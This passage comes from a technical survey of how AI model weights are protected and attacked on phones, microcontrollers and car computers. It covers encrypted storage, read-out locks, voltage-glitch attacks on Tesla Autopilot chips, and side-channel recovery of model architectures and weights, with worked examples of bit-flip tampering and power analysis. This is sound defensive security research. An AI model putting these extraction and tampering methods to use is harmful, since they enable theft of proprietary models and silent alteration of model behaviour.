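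| Test | Speedup over simple TrustZone version | Speedup over optimised TrustZone version |
|---|---|---|
| First token, nothing kept in memory | 7.15× on average, up to 14.44× | 1.85× on average, up to 2.42× |
| First token, several models sharing a 4 GB cache | 8.84× on average | Up to 2.53× |
| Ten multi-step "agent" tasks | 14.15× on average, up to 24.30× | 2.94× on average, up to 4.05× |

Much of the speedup over the simple version comes from the NPU, so the optimised version is the more informative comparison. With no other load, FlexServe and the optimised version took about equally long to produce a first token, but FlexServe became up to 3.05 times faster as the memory filled up. FlexServe generated tokens 3 percent more slowly on average than the unprotected system, and other apps kept 97.2 percent of their normal performance.

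Wu and colleagues did not run TZ-LLM itself, so the table does not directly compare it with FlexServe. Their optimised version shares TZ-LLM's main ideas, though, so FlexServe is probably faster than TZ-LLM on a busy phone. Wang and colleagues had considered the second set of address tables and rejected it, partly because it slows down other apps the whole time it is on, by 2 percent on average and up to 9.8 percent in their tests. FlexServe can switch it off while no model is running, but Wang and colleagues point out that the protected memory must be wiped first. A phone therefore cannot keep a model ready in memory without slowing down its other apps.

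FlexServe protects the model's weights better than it protects the user's prompts and answers. If someone types a prompt into an ordinary app, a compromised operating system can read both the prompt and the answer. Both systems' threat models also exclude physical attacks and side channels. TrustZone does not encrypt memory, so attacker C may be able to read the weights from the wires to a separate memory chip.

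### Dividing the NPU in hardware

TZ-LLM and FlexServe allow only one domain to use the NPU at a time. In *sNPU*, Feng, Feng and colleagues (2024) redesigned the NPU so that secure and non-secure jobs can run on it together. This could make better use of the chip, since most of the workloads they examined used less than half of a TPU core's computing capacity.

Running jobs together creates a new way for data to leak. An NPU keeps weights in a scratchpad, a small, fast memory next to its arithmetic units. The weights are plaintext there even if the chip encrypts its main memory, so another job could read them. LeftoverLocals, a vulnerability in products from Apple, AMD and Qualcomm, exposed data from models through this kind of local memory.

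sNPU isolates jobs from each other in the scratchpad and on the links between NPU cores. It also checks the NPU's access to main memory one tile at a time, a tile being the block of numbers that the NPU processes in one go. Conventional checks slow an NPU down by up to 20 percent, and on a prototype the new ones cost practically nothing. They added less than 1 percent to the hardware. A small trusted program does the remaining security checks, so the driver and the compiler can stay outside the secure domain. The drawback is that all this requires a new chip, whereas TZ-LLM and FlexServe run on boards that people can already buy.

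### Shielding only part of a model

Before these systems existed, many researchers put only the part of a model they considered sensitive in a TEE and ran the rest on an unprotected GPU, because running a whole model in a TEE without an accelerator can make it about 50 times slower. They assumed that the exposed part would give an attacker little more information than the model's answers already did.

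Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2023) tested this assumption in *No Privacy Left Outside* and found it to be wrong. They chose one published design for each of five ways to divide a model:

- the last layers in the TEE;
- the first layers in the TEE;
- the 1 percent of weights with the largest values in the TEE;
- a random 20 percent of the layers in the TEE;
- all the non-linear layers in the TEE, with the remaining weights scrambled.

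The attacker combines the part of the model left outside the trusted execution environment (TEE) with a similar public model, then trains the result on a limited number of the protected model's answers. This is realistic because many companies start from a public model themselves. With partial shielding, the stolen copies were 3.76 to 3.92 times as accurate as those made when the whole model was in the TEE, compared with 4.24 times with no protection. Partial shielding therefore left the attacker with 85 to 90 percent of the accuracy gain over full shielding that was possible with no protection. It did somewhat better against membership inference, an attack that reveals whether a particular record was in the training data. The attacker's accuracy there was 1.16 to 1.28 times that under full shielding, compared with 1.36 times with no protection.

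Zhang and colleagues attribute the weakness of earlier designs to training the model on private data before dividing it, because that training changed weights throughout the model. Shielding more of the model helps, but the amount needed varied so much between models and datasets that they found no general rule for choosing it. Their own design, TEESlice, divides the model before training on private data. It leaves a public model unchanged outside the trusted execution environment (TEE) and trains small private additions that stay inside. In their tests, this was as secure as shielding the whole model, with less than a tenth of the overhead and no loss of accuracy.

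These experiments assumed models that return only a label, such as the name of an object in a picture. Zhang and colleagues checked 24 Android apps and found that all of them worked this way. But a chatbot's answer reveals much more than a label, so the numbers may not apply to language models.

Later work has not solved the shortcut's problems. Scrambling the exposed weights did not work with quantization, which stores weights in fewer bits to save memory. TSQP solved that by training the model differently, but Wang and colleagues note that attacks using public models can still defeat designs that rely on scrambling. They also criticise TEESlice for requiring changes to the model and leaving some of the weights outside the TEE. The second criticism seems weak with regard to secrecy, because those weights are already public, but an attacker could still tamper with the calculations done outside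 the TEE.

The main argument for partial shielding was that shielding the whole model slowed it fiftyfold, but this no longer applies where the secure domain can use the NPU. TZ-LLM and FlexServe both protect the whole model and generate text within about 5 percent of unprotected speed on average. Partial shielding is still useful on devices whose secure domain can't use the accelerator, and there a design like TEESlice, which divides the model before training, is the safer choice.

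## How are model weights encrypted in storage?

TrustZone controls which software can read the weights on a running chip, but it can't protect a memory chip that someone has taken off the board. The STM32N6 has no internal flash memory, so its firmware and weights usually sit in a separate standard flash chip, which anyone with a cheap reader can copy. On a phone, a user can extract the model file without a reader by unpacking the app package, which is a compressed archive. The model file usually contains the architecture as well as the weights.

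Encryption makes a copy of the stored weights useless without the key, but an attacker who owns the device can try to extract the key or read the weights once the device decrypts them.

### How many apps encrypt their models?

*Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2020) examined 46,753 Android apps from one American and two Chinese app stores and found 1,468 that contained a model. The researchers identified encrypted models by checking whether the data looked random, as encrypted data does. By this test, 602 of the apps (41 percent) did not protect their models at all. The researchers also ran protected apps on their own phone and searched its memory for the decrypted model, which worked for 66 percent of the apps they tested. Many developers license the same model from one supplier, so 18 extracted models were enough to expose 347 apps.

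Later counts found even less encryption. *An Empirical Study of AI Techniques in Mobile Applications* (Li and colleagues, 2024) applied the same randomness test to a larger collection and found that only 520 models, or 0.25 percent, were encrypted. *DeMistify* (Ren, Zuo and colleagues) examined 15,435 models from 1,511 popular Google Play apps and found that 61 percent were plaintext, 37 percent had formats that common tools can't read, and 2 percent were encrypted. Both studies count models instead of apps and draw mainly on Google Play, where Sun and colleagues had also found much less protection than in the Chinese stores. Both use apps from 2021 or earlier, so they don't show what Android developers do now.

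In a count from November 2026, Agyemang, Asante and colleagues found plaintext weights in 368 of 1,137 model files and bundles collected from Apple's operating systems (*Harvesting Apple's Orchard*, 2026). The count covers Apple's own system models, which do jobs such as filtering text messages and predicting battery use. Apple may not consider some of these, such as the battery predictor, worth encrypting.

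Apple offers app developers encryption for their models. According to Pastuszak's *From .mlmodel to encrypted .mlmodelc* (2026), Apple's tools encrypt the model with AES-128, a standard cipher with a 128-bit key, and the phone downloads the key from Apple when the app first runs. Pastuszak could not extract the key, so he attached a debugger to the running app and fed the model inputs of his choice. Ren and colleagues automated a similar method on Android and got correct results from 1,250 of their 1,511 apps. Such methods let a thief use a model without seeing its weights.

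Encryption in software still makes theft harder. In *THEMIS* (2025), Sun and colleagues' extraction method failed on nearly half of the encrypted models in several apps, partly because the apps used unfamiliar decryption functions. But *Breaking SafetyCore* (2025) points out that someone with privileged access to the phone can capture a model as the app loads it. To stop this attacker, the chip has to prevent the operating system from accessing both the key and the decrypted weights.

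### From the device key to the model file

Hardware protection starts with a device key that software can't read. On the STM32N6, the device maker burns a 128-bit AES key for the firmware into one-time fuses, according to STMicroelectronics' *Security with STM32N6*.

Some chips derive the key from a physically unclonable function (PUF), a circuit whose output depends on tiny random differences from manufacturing. NXP, a Dutch chip company, uses on-chip memory called SRAM for this. When the power comes on, each SRAM cell settles at 0 or 1. Most cells settle the same way every time, in a pattern that differs from chip to chip. A few cells vary between starts, so the chip computes an "activation code" during set-up and later uses it to correct these differences. It can then rebuild the same key at every start, and an attacker who opens the chip while it is off finds no stored key. During set-up,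 the chip also generates a separate random key for each region of flash.

The device key usually doesn't encrypt the model directly. It protects a model key, and the model key encrypts the file:

1. The developer generates a random model key and encrypts the model file with it.
2. For each device, the developer or the device itself encrypts the model key with the device key. Engineers call the result a wrapped key.
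3. The flash chip stores the encrypted file and the wrapped key.
4. At start-up, the chip unwraps the model key internally and loads it into its decryption hardware.

This arrangement lets the maker replace a model key without changing the fuses. The chip can also prevent most of its software from reading its keys. On the STM32H7S, a microcontroller without an NPU, each boot stage sets up the decryption hardware and then makes its keys unreadable to later stages.

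In a toy version with two-digit numbers, encrypting means adding the key and dropping any hundreds. Both devices below store the same weight, 42.

| | Device A | Device B |
|---|---|---|
| Device key (secret) | 25 | 68 |
| Model key (secret) | 71 | 30 |
| Wrapped key in flash | 71 + 25 = 96 | 30 + 68 = 98 |
| Encrypted weight in flash | 42 + 71 = 113, stored as 13 | 42 + 30 = 72 |

An attacker who extracts device A's key, 25, can compute 96 − 25 = 71 to get the second key, and then 13 − 71 = −58, which becomes 42 after adding 100. The same key fails on device B, where 98 − 25 = 73 and 72 − 73 = −1, which becomes 99, the wrong value. If the maker had put the keys 25 and 71 into every unit, the attacker could decrypt the flash of every device in the product line and any later update encrypted under those keys.

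Separate keys for each device protect whatever differs between devices, such as a model trained on one customer's data, but not a model that every unit shares. They also force an attacker to break a device again after each update, and they stop a counterfeiter from copying one flash chip onto many boards.

STMicroelectronics' *How to use MCE for encryption/decryption on STM32 MCUs* (2024) recommends a different key for each device. It explains that a manufacturer might still prefer a shared key because the factory can then write the same encrypted image to every flash chip. With separate keys, each device has to re-encrypt the image for itself the first time it starts, which takes longer.

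### Where the plaintext appears

A chip can decrypt the whole model at load time or decrypt each piece as it is read from flash. Loading the whole model into internal memory keeps the decrypted weights inside the chip, but the model has to fit. The STM32H7S has at most 456 KB of continuous internal memory, and the boot software takes about 70 KB of that. Larger models can go into a separate memory chip, where ST recommends encrypting them again with a key that changes at every start.

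A chip that decrypts on the fly has a cipher engine between the flash and the internal bus. Software reads the flash as if it were plaintext, and the engine decrypts each block as it is read. On the STM32H7S, this takes 25 clock cycles per 16 bytes in the most secure mode and 11 in the fastest. But the engine decrypts for any software with permission to read those addresses, so the chip still needs secure and non-secure domains.

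The STM32N6 can decrypt weights later still, inside the NPU, which adds three or four cycles of delay. STMicroelectronics' *ST Neural-ART NPU* states that the data never leaves the NPU unencrypted, but it also describes an exception for layers that run on the ordinary processor. That processor can't decrypt the weights, so the NPU decrypts them into a temporary area of working memory. Software that controls the NPU could presumably use this function to decrypt other weights.

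Applications on larger edge computers often decrypt the model themselves. In its documentation for OpenVINO, its software for running models, Intel tells developers to decrypt the model into a temporary block of memory before loading it. In Huawei's *Solution Overview* for its Ascend edge devices, a central service supplies the key, and the software decrypts the model in the container (an isolated software package) that runs it.

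| Method | Where plaintext weights appear |
|---|---|
| Application decrypts the file | Ordinary working memory, which a compromised operating system can read |
| Chip loads the model into internal memory | Internal memory |
| Chip decrypts at the flash interface | Internal bus and caches, and any software allowed to read that flash |
| NPU decrypts its own input | Inside the NPU, plus working memory for layers that run on the processor |

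### Reused keystreams and altered weights

The fast mode on the STM32H7S is counter mode. The cipher encrypts a series of counter values to produce a keystream, a sequence of random-looking bytes. The chip combines the keystream with the data by XOR, which gives 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they match. Applying the same keystream to the encrypted data restores the original.

This is secure only if the chip never uses the same keystream for two different pieces of data. Suppose a developer updates two bytes of weights in the same place in flash without changing the key or the starting counter. In hexadecimal, with two characters per byte:

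| | Byte 1 | Byte 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Keystream | 9E | 41 |
| Old weights | 2A | 17 |
| New weights | 2C | 90 |
| Old weights as stored (XOR keystream) | B4 | 56 |
| New weights as stored (XOR keystream) | B2 | D1 |
| The two stored versions XORed | 06 | 87 |
| The two sets of weights XORed | 06 | 87 |

The last two rows are equal because the keystream cancels out. An attacker who copies the flash before and after the update learns which bits changed, without knowing the key. If the old weights are public, perhaps because the developer started from an open model, XORing 2A 17 with 06 87 gives the new weights, 2C 90. ST therefore tells developers who use this mode to re-encrypt the whole region after any change, with a new key or a new starting value, and to block further writing when they finish.

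Counter mode also lets an attacker alter weights without reading them. In the old weights, flipping the top bit of the first stored byte changes it from B4 to 34, which the chip decrypts to AA. If the weight is a signed 8-bit number, its value goes from +42 to −86, and the chip cannot detect the change.

ST describes its slower block mode as resilient against such bit flips. In that mode, one flipped bit scrambles the whole block, so the attacker can't choose the result. But the weights are still altered, so the chip needs an integrity check. It also needs a freshness check to detect an old block put back at the same address.

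Agyemang and colleagues edited 16 bytes in the weights of a model that predicts users' interactions, and its answer changed for seven of eight test inputs. They did this on a virtual iPhone whose system protections they had disabled. The operating system verifies its own files at start-up, but the researchers saw no check when it loaded the model. On an ordinary phone, an attacker would first have to defeat the start-up check.

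Secure boot can verify the model's weights if the developer includes them in the signed image. As with the H100's firmware, the chip should check its own internal copy, because an attacker with access to the wires to external flash could supply genuine data for the check and altered data afterwards.

### What chip makers document

The STM32N6 has two separate encryption systems, one for external memory and one on the NPU's connections to the bus. According to ST's page on NPU encryption, keys are 128 bits long and the result depends on the address, so the same weights encrypt differently at different addresses. The page doesn't name the cipher or mention an integrity check, and it treats key supply and management as out of scope. It also tells developers to keep the cipher's other settings as secret as possible, although a good cipher should need only the key to be secret.

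Encrypting twice with the same settings restores the original data. XOR with a keystream has this property, but some block ciphers could have it too. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether updating a model under the same key would leak information as in the example above. ST's current software fixes every setting except the key, so changing the key with each update is the safe choice.

The NPU feature can encrypt only the weights, not the model's intermediate results or the list of commands that the NPU follows, which may reveal the architecture. In STMicroelectronics' *How to start with Weights encryption using ST Neural-ART NPU on STM32N6*, the developer sends the unencrypted weights to a board, whose NPU encrypts and returns them. Someone with access to the developer's computer or the board could steal the unencrypted weights. ST's sample project also comes with a published default key,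 which a careless developer could leave in a product.

The other encryption system had a more serious fault. STMicroelectronics warned in *STM32Cube software MCE driver encryption with zero value key in STM32N6* (2025) that a driver error made the chip encrypt external memory with a key of all zeros. An attacker with physical access might be able to read that memory. Developers would probably not have noticed the problem in testing, because data encrypted with a zero key still looks scrambled in flash and decrypts correctly on the chip.

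Some **NXP MCX N** microcontrollers include an NPU. NXP's *Advanced Security* lists a PUF-based identity and on-the-fly "encryption and authentication" of code and data in external flash. Authentication would detect the altered weight in the example above. The description does not specify whether the feature also guarantees freshness.

**Synaptics Astra.** Synaptics says its compiler can produce a model that is "signed and encrypted" for secure inference. A buyer would still need to ask which cipher it uses, who holds the key and whether each device has its own key.

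All of these systems also need protection against attackers who infer keys or weights from a chip's power use or emissions. ST claims such protection for the STM32H7S's slowest cipher mode but not for its faster ones.

### Releasing the key only to an attested server

A rented server doesn't need a permanent copy of the model key. The model's owner can keep the key in a separate key service and release it each time the server starts:

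1. The owner encrypts the model and uploads only the encrypted file.
2. The server starts a confidential virtual machine, which generates a new pair of keys and keeps the private one in its protected memory.
3. In answer to a challenge from the key service, the virtual machine returns an attestation report that contains its public key.
4. The key service verifies this report and the accelerator's own.
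5. If everything is acceptable, the service encrypts the model key with the virtual machine's public key and sends it. The host can't decrypt it.
6. The virtual machine decrypts the model and sends it to the accelerator over a protected link.

Some suppliers of mobile models also withhold the key until an app passes a licence check. The check shows that the customer has paid but, unlike attestation, does not show which software will receive the key.

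This design keeps the key from attacker B, who controls the host, as long as the TEE remains secure. The key service also has to guard against relayed reports and genuine machines held by unauthorized parties. It can refuse to send a key to a compromised machine, but it can't take back a key it has already released or weights the machine has already decrypted.

*GuardAIn*, a design for server NPUs, removes the virtual machine from this chain. The NPU attests itself and sets up separate encrypted channels with the model's owner and the user, who need not trust each other. It accepts the model and the data in encrypted form, so neither party has to trust any software on the host.

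## What stops someone reading the firmware out of a chip?

Encrypting the weights achieves little if an attacker can plug in a cable and read the key or the decrypted weights from the chip. Engineers need such a connection during development, and read-out protection is the setting that closes it before the product goes on sale. It also protects the firmware, which an attacker may want to copy or search for bugs.

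The most direct way to read the firmware is through the debug port, a few pins that let an engineer stop the processor and inspect its memory. STMicroelectronics' *Introduction to security for STM32 MCUs* (2026) describes it as the first thing an attacker with physical access tries. Many chips also have a bootloader, a small built-in program that factories use to install firmware. It reads and writes memory on command over USB or another serial connection. An attacker can also load a program into the chip's working memory, start the chip from there, and use the program to read out the flash.

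### Protection levels on the STM32

Most STM32 microcontrollers with internal flash control all of these routes with one setting:

| Level | Access from outside | Going back to a lower level |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Everything is open | Already the lowest level |
| 0.5 (only on chips with TrustZone) | Non-secure domain only | To level 0: erases all flash |
| 1 | No access to flash, though the chip's own firmware can still use it | To level 0: erases all flash. To level 0.5: erases only the non-secure part |
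| 2 | Debug port off, most settings frozen | Impossible on most chips |

Anyone holding the chip can remove a Level 1 lock, but the chip erases the firmware first. This protects the secrets but also lets a vandal wipe the product. Level 2 is permanent on most chips, so the maker may be unable to examine a faulty device that a customer returns.

Newer STM32 chips are designed to avoid this drawback. The STM32C5 has no level 1, according to STMicroelectronics' *Getting started with STM32C5 security*, and a device maker can reopen level 2 with a password, which the maker has to set before locking the chip. Because the password can reopen the chip, it is worth stealing, especially if the maker uses the same one in every unit.

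The STM32H5 replaces the levels with "product states" that follow the chip's life. ST ships the chip in the Open state. During Provisioning, the device maker installs the fixed code that secure boot depends on. In the TZ-Closed state, developers can still debug non-secure software, but the secure domain is locked. The maker ships products as either Closed or Locked. The Locked state is permanent, but with a valid certificate the maker can reopen a Closed chip that a customer has returned, or allow a temporary debugging session.

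The STM32N6, which has no internal flash, keeps its product state in one-time fuses and guards debug access with 128-bit protection.

A lock can also block some ways of reading the firmware but miss others. *One Exploit to Rule them All?* (2020) tested chips that other companies make as substitutes for ST's. At level 1, a debugger could no longer read the flash directly. But the GD32VF103 still let any program in working memory read it, and the researchers copied the whole firmware within a minute. On the CKS32F103, they made the processor fetch the data piece by piece, which took ten minutes.

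### How a brief disturbance opens a lock

Even a lock without such gaps depends on the chip checking it correctly. Fault injection disturbs the chip at the moment of the check.

A processor works in steps timed by a clock. In each step, signals pass through a chain of logic gates and must reach the storage cells at the end before the next tick. If the supply voltage dips, the gates switch more slowly, so some signals arrive late and the cells store wrong values. The chip usually crashes or keeps running normally, but occasionally the processor skips or misreads one instruction.

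Suppose the firmware handles a read command by comparing the protection level with 0 and jumping to an error message if they differ. If the fault makes the processor skip the jump, it continues to the next instruction, which sends out the memory contents, so the attacker can read them without guessing a password or breaking a cipher.

*SoK* (2025), an introduction to the subject, traces research on such faults back to a 1975 paper about cosmic rays disrupting circuits in satellites. Attackers now mostly use voltage dips, irregular clock ticks, electromagnetic pulses and lasers, varying the timing and strength of the disturbance until it has a useful effect. *Injecting Software Vulnerabilities with Voltage Glitching* (2019) searched the settings exhaustively because the effect of any one is hard to predict.

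ST estimates that equipment for attacks that leave the chip intact costs thousands to tens of thousands of dollars. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (Breier and Hou, 2026) gives tens of dollars for voltage faults and a few hundred for electromagnetic pulses. The lower figures fit the published attacks better.

Many of those attacks were on cars. Milburn (2018), in *There Will Be Glitches*, used voltage faults to bypass the check protecting an instrument cluster's memory. According to Breier and Hou, reading the complete firmware took about three days and 300,000 attempts. In 2020, researchers used the same method to defeat the read-out protection of immobilisers, which keep a car from starting without its key. Pozzobon (2023) used electromagnetic pulses to run unauthorised code on Volkswagen and BMW gateway units without modifying the hardware.

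Breier and Hou compared ten published attacks on car electronics. In seven, the attacker got in through a debug, programming, boot, diagnostic or update mechanism, and five of those seven used a fault to defeat a check. They chose the ten as illustrations, so the counts do not show how common each method is.

AI chips were vulnerable too. *The Forgotten Threat of Voltage Glitching* (2021) described an attack that defeated the root of trust of NVIDIA's Tegra X2, a processor with a built-in GPU. NVIDIA repeated the experiments, confirmed that the weakness also affected earlier chips and proposed measures to make the attack less effective. A firmware patch could not easily prevent the attack.

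### The Tesla Autopilot computer

Tesla used the same NVIDIA chip, also known as Parker, in the Autopilot computers it introduced in 2016 and 2017. In 2019 it switched to its own chip. In December 2023, Christian Werling, Niclas Kühnapfel and Hans Niklas Jacob, doctoral students at the Technical University of Berlin, showed at the Chaos Computer Club's congress that a voltage fault could defeat Tesla's chip as well.

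The board they attacked, Hardware 3, carries two of Tesla's chips. *Glitching AP4*, a later talk by Kühnapfel, Werling and colleagues, lists twelve main processor cores, a GPU and a two-core NPU on each chip, and gives the chip's speed as 72 trillion operations a second. A separate security processor on the chip checks the signatures of the software before it starts.

Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2024) describes the attack in detail. Luckily for the students, the security processor had its own power supply line, so they could disturb it with a small home-made circuit. They still needed several months to shape the voltage dip. They narrowed the timing to a window of 25 microseconds, which still spans 40,000 clock cycles at 1.6 gigahertz. Eventually a fault made the chip start a recovery version of Linux that allows remote login.

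This gave them root access, or full control of the operating system. According to the abstract of their talk, the Chaos Computer Club's *Back in the Driver's Seat* (2023), the attack can extract arbitrary code and user data. The keys they obtained included one unique to the board, which the Autopilot uses to prove its identity to Tesla's servers. They also recovered a deleted video with GPS coordinates and found a hidden mode, nicknamed "Elon mode", that lets the car drive without the driver's hands on the wheel.

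Neither the abstract nor Keysight's account mentions decrypted model weights. Keysight notes that encryption kept the team from accessing part of the data, although the team obtained some of Tesla's proprietary material.

The tools cost about €600, according to Hackread's *Researchers Crack Tesla Autopilot with 'Elon Mode,' Access Critical Data*, and the board came from a scrapped car. Hackread also cites the German magazine *Der Spiegel*'s view that nobody could realistically do this to someone else's parked Tesla. That is reassuring for drivers, but Tesla's AI model is still exposed because a thief can buy a board and work on it at home. The attack combines attacker C's cheap tools with attacker D's unlimited time, and it does not require opening the chip's package.

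Keysight, which sells equipment for such tests, called the method the most basic form of fault injection and was surprised that the chip had no protection against it. Risk ratings may partly explain the lack of protection. Breier and Hou found that two of the three example methods in the car industry's security standard rate every attack that needs physical access as "very low" in feasibility. Under those two methods, an attack through an open debug port on a key shared by a whole fleet gets the same rating as an attack on a key inside a certified security chip.

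### Hardware 4 and other recent cases

Tesla's next board, Hardware 4, came out in 2023 with a three-core NPU rated at more than 216 trillion operations a second. In *Glitching AP4*, the Berlin researchers and Oleg Drokin, an independent researcher, report that they found "no new mitigations" and that essentially the same attack worked, although they had to remove more components from the board.

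The fault hits the first check in secure boot, where the chip compares the hash of the root certificate with a fixed value. If the chip wrongly accepts the attacker's certificate, it also accepts all later software signed under it, so a single fault is enough. On the one chip measured, 292 of 60,083 attempts succeeded. At 33 attempts a second, the whole run took half an hour, with a success about every six seconds. The first attacker needed months to prepare, but others can follow the published work.

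Tesla encrypts the weights on Hardware 4, and the decrypted weights never leave the NPU's secure memory. But the key that decrypts them passes through the ordinary memory of another small processor on the chip. Kühnapfel and colleagues list this key among the things an attacker can extract. Someone with the key and the encrypted file could decrypt the model on any computer, without accessing the NPU's memory. The researchers describe this as a threat to Tesla's weights but do not report having decrypted a model.

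This appears to be the most recent public attack of its kind on a chip with an NPU. In 2025 the Berlin team published *Three Glitches to Rule One Car*, a broader study of the computer in a connected electric car. According to Breier and Hou, voltage faults broke two of the computer's subsystems and an electromagnetic fault broke the remaining one.

Access to Autopilot data has also mattered in court. Tesla said in a lawsuit that it could not find the data from a crash. A hacker known as greentheonly found it within minutes in a copy of the Autopilot unit's contents, according to *The Washington Post*, quoted in FlowingData's *Hacker accesses crash data against Tesla in 243m ruling* (2025). The copy may not have come from a voltage fault, but the case shows why accident investigators might want the access that read-out protection blocks. Kühnapfel and colleagues expect such independent analysis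 to become harder.

### Defences and the evidence for them

A voltage monitor resets the chip when its supply voltage leaves the normal range, and a clock monitor reacts to irregular ticks. ST recommends clock monitoring where available, along with internal clock sources and voltage regulators, which are harder to tamper with, but it gives no test results for any of these measures. A monitor has to react before the fault takes effect, and one that measures only the supply voltage may miss an electromagnetic pulse aimed at another part of the chip.

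Repeating a check forces the attacker to succeed more than once. On Hardware 4, one attempt in 206 worked. If the chip made the same check twice and the two faults were independent, about one attempt in 42,000 would work, and the average wait would grow from six seconds to 21 minutes, or to three days with three checks. These figures are optimistic, because one disturbance may affect several checks at once. Breier and Hou cite work showing that lockstep chips, in which two processor cores run the same program and compare results, are also susceptible to faults, even when certified to the car industry's highest safety level.

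Software can also encode its decisions so that a fault rarely turns one valid value into another. If a single bit records whether the chip is locked, flipping that bit unlocks it. ST's example instead uses the eight-bit values B4 and C3 (in hexadecimal) for "true" and "false". They differ in six bits, so a fault would have to flip exactly those six to turn one into the other. A fault can still make the processor skip the instruction that compares them, so ST also advises programmers to count the steps of a critical routine and check at the end that none is missing.

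Random delays make the timing of the check unpredictable. If the check were equally likely to happen at any of a hundred moments, and the attacker couldn't detect when it began, the average wait on Hardware 4 would rise from six seconds to about ten minutes. Random delays alone would not stop a patient attacker. Pozzobon found that even random settings for the electromagnetic pulses led to code execution in a reasonable time.

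The protection with the best evidence is keeping keys in hardware that software can't read. The Hardware 4 attack exposed the keys that passed through a processor's memory, but the chip's root keys, which stay in dedicated slots of its encryption hardware, seemed to be safe. A hardware lock is less certain to help, because a fault can change a hardware setting too. *The Forgotten Threat of Voltage Glitching* describes an attack in which faults in a chip's security registers exposed its bootloader code.

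Breier and Hou argue that having a countermeasure doesn't show that it works. For the most important checks, they want testers to try fault injection on the actual product and report how often the attack succeeds. ST itself says that general-purpose microcontrollers are not the best choice against the most advanced physical attacks, and suggests adding a secure element, a separate chip certified to resist them. A secure element can protect the model key, but it can't run the neural network, so the main chip must still handle the decrypted weights.

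## What do power use and radio emissions reveal about a model?

A chip's power use and electromagnetic field vary slightly with the numbers it is processing. An attacker who records these variations while a model runs can work out parts of the model without reading any memory or disturbing the chip. Engineers call this kind of leak a side channel.

A chip represents each bit as a high or low voltage. Changing a bit takes current, while keeping it the same takes almost none, so the chip's power use leaks information about its data. When the chip overwrites a number in a register (a small store beside its arithmetic units), power use rises with the number of bits that change, called the Hamming distance. On the wires of a bus, power use tends to follow the number of 1s in the value, called the Hamming weight. Changing currents also create a changing magnetic field, so a small coil held near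 the chip can pick up the same information.

### Guessing one weight at a time

An attacker can't read a weight straight off a trace, the recording of a single run, because many other circuits are switching at the same time. Correlation power analysis solves this with statistics. The attacker feeds the chip many known inputs and records a trace for each. For every possible value of the weight (256 values for an 8-bit weight), the attacker calculates how the power use should vary from one input to the next. The value whose predictions best match the measurements is probably the right one.

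In a small example, the secret weight is 5 and the chip's power use follows the number of 1s in the binary product of weight and input. The table shows the predicted power use for three of the 256 candidate weights.

| Input | Measured power | 1s predicted for weight 5 | 1s predicted for weight 6 | 1s predicted for weight 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8.1 | 4 (15 is 1111 in binary) | 2 | 4 |
| 7 | 6.9 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
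| 10 | 7.2 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 13 | 5.8 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Correlation with the measurements | | 0.99 | −0.77 | 0.99 |

The measurements rule out 6 but can't distinguish 5 from 10, because doubling a number shifts its binary digits without changing how many are 1s. They can distinguish the two once the chip adds the product to a nonzero running total. If the total starts at 1, the predicted counts of 1s become 1, 2, 4, 2 for a weight of 5 and 5, 4, 4, 3 for a weight of 10.

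Running totals also make it possible to attack a whole layer. Each output of a layer is a long sum of inputs multiplied by weights, and the chip usually adds it up in steps. An attacker who has found the first weight can calculate the total so far, then test values for the second weight, and so on. If each weight has 256 possible values, finding n weights this way takes 256 × n guesses. If only the finished sum leaked, the attacker would have to guess all the weights together, which takes 256 to the power n guesses. For four weights, that is 1,024 guesses compared with about 4.3 billion.

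### Recovering the architecture

The architecture is easier to recover than the weights, because different layers take different amounts of time and leave different patterns, often visible in a single trace. It is also less valuable, since many products use a published architecture. But attacks on the weights usually depend on knowing it, because the attacker has to know which numbers the chip multiplies and in what order.

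An early paper, *CSI Neural Network* (Batina, Bhasin and colleagues, 2018), recovered a small network's layers, neurons, activation functions (the non-linear steps between layers) and weights. Once the network was known, a single measurement was enough to recover its input as well. The targets were simple microcontrollers, and the attack on the weights failed on the 32-bit one, according to the survey of earlier work in *TPUXtract* (Kurian, Dubey and colleagues, 2025).

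TPUXtract is an attack on Google's Edge TPU, a commercial accelerator with a secret internal design, made for small devices. The researchers removed the fan and heat sink from a development board and scanned the chip in a 10-by-10 grid to find the spot with the strongest signal. They recorded the signal there while the chip ran the unknown model. To identify the model's first layer, they ran about 5,500 possible layers on the same chip, recorded each one once, and chose the one whose signal matched best. They then kept that layer fixed and repeated the process for the next. Testing two layers together would have meant about 30 million candidates.

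Across 18 real models with 28 to 242 layers, Kurian and colleagues recovered the layer settings with an average accuracy of 99.91 percent. In one of the few errors, they identified a layer with 965 nodes as having 963. The attack takes about three hours per layer, or three and a half days for the shallowest model and a month for the deepest. It does not recover weights. It also can't tell which earlier layers feed a "concatenate" layer, which joins two outputs, and the accuracy figure assumes that the attacker guesses those connections correctly. The attacker must also be able to run other models on the same setup. Secure boot might prevent that on a finished product, but the attacker could perhaps use an identical development board instead.

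Some attackers don't need to touch the device. *Peering Inside the Black-Box*, by Xiao, Feng and colleagues, describes ModelSpy, an attack that recovers a model's complete architecture from a GPU's emissions. The paper, presented at a security conference in 2026, reports that the attack works from several metres away, even through walls. According to Popular Science's *How hackers can break into AI servers with an off-the-shelf antenna*, it identifies the layer structure with up to 97.6 percent accuracy.

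Software can sometimes measure power too, which makes these attacks possible for attackers A and B. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues, 2026) notes that a processor's built-in counters can reveal a model's architecture but may be too coarse to reveal its weights. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi, 2026) describes a remote power attack that steals the data users feed to a model on rented FPGAs, which are chips whose circuits customers can reconfigure. Power readings can also help an inspector. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses the current a GPU draws to check whether the GPU is running the work its operator declared.

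### Recovering the weights

In *BarraCUDA*, Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023) were the first to extract weights from a GPU through its physical emissions. They attacked two of NVIDIA's small Jetson computers, which run AI in products such as robots and cameras. After removing the heat sinks, they placed a probe between capacitors beside the chip. They had first practised on their own models to learn when the chip uses each weight.

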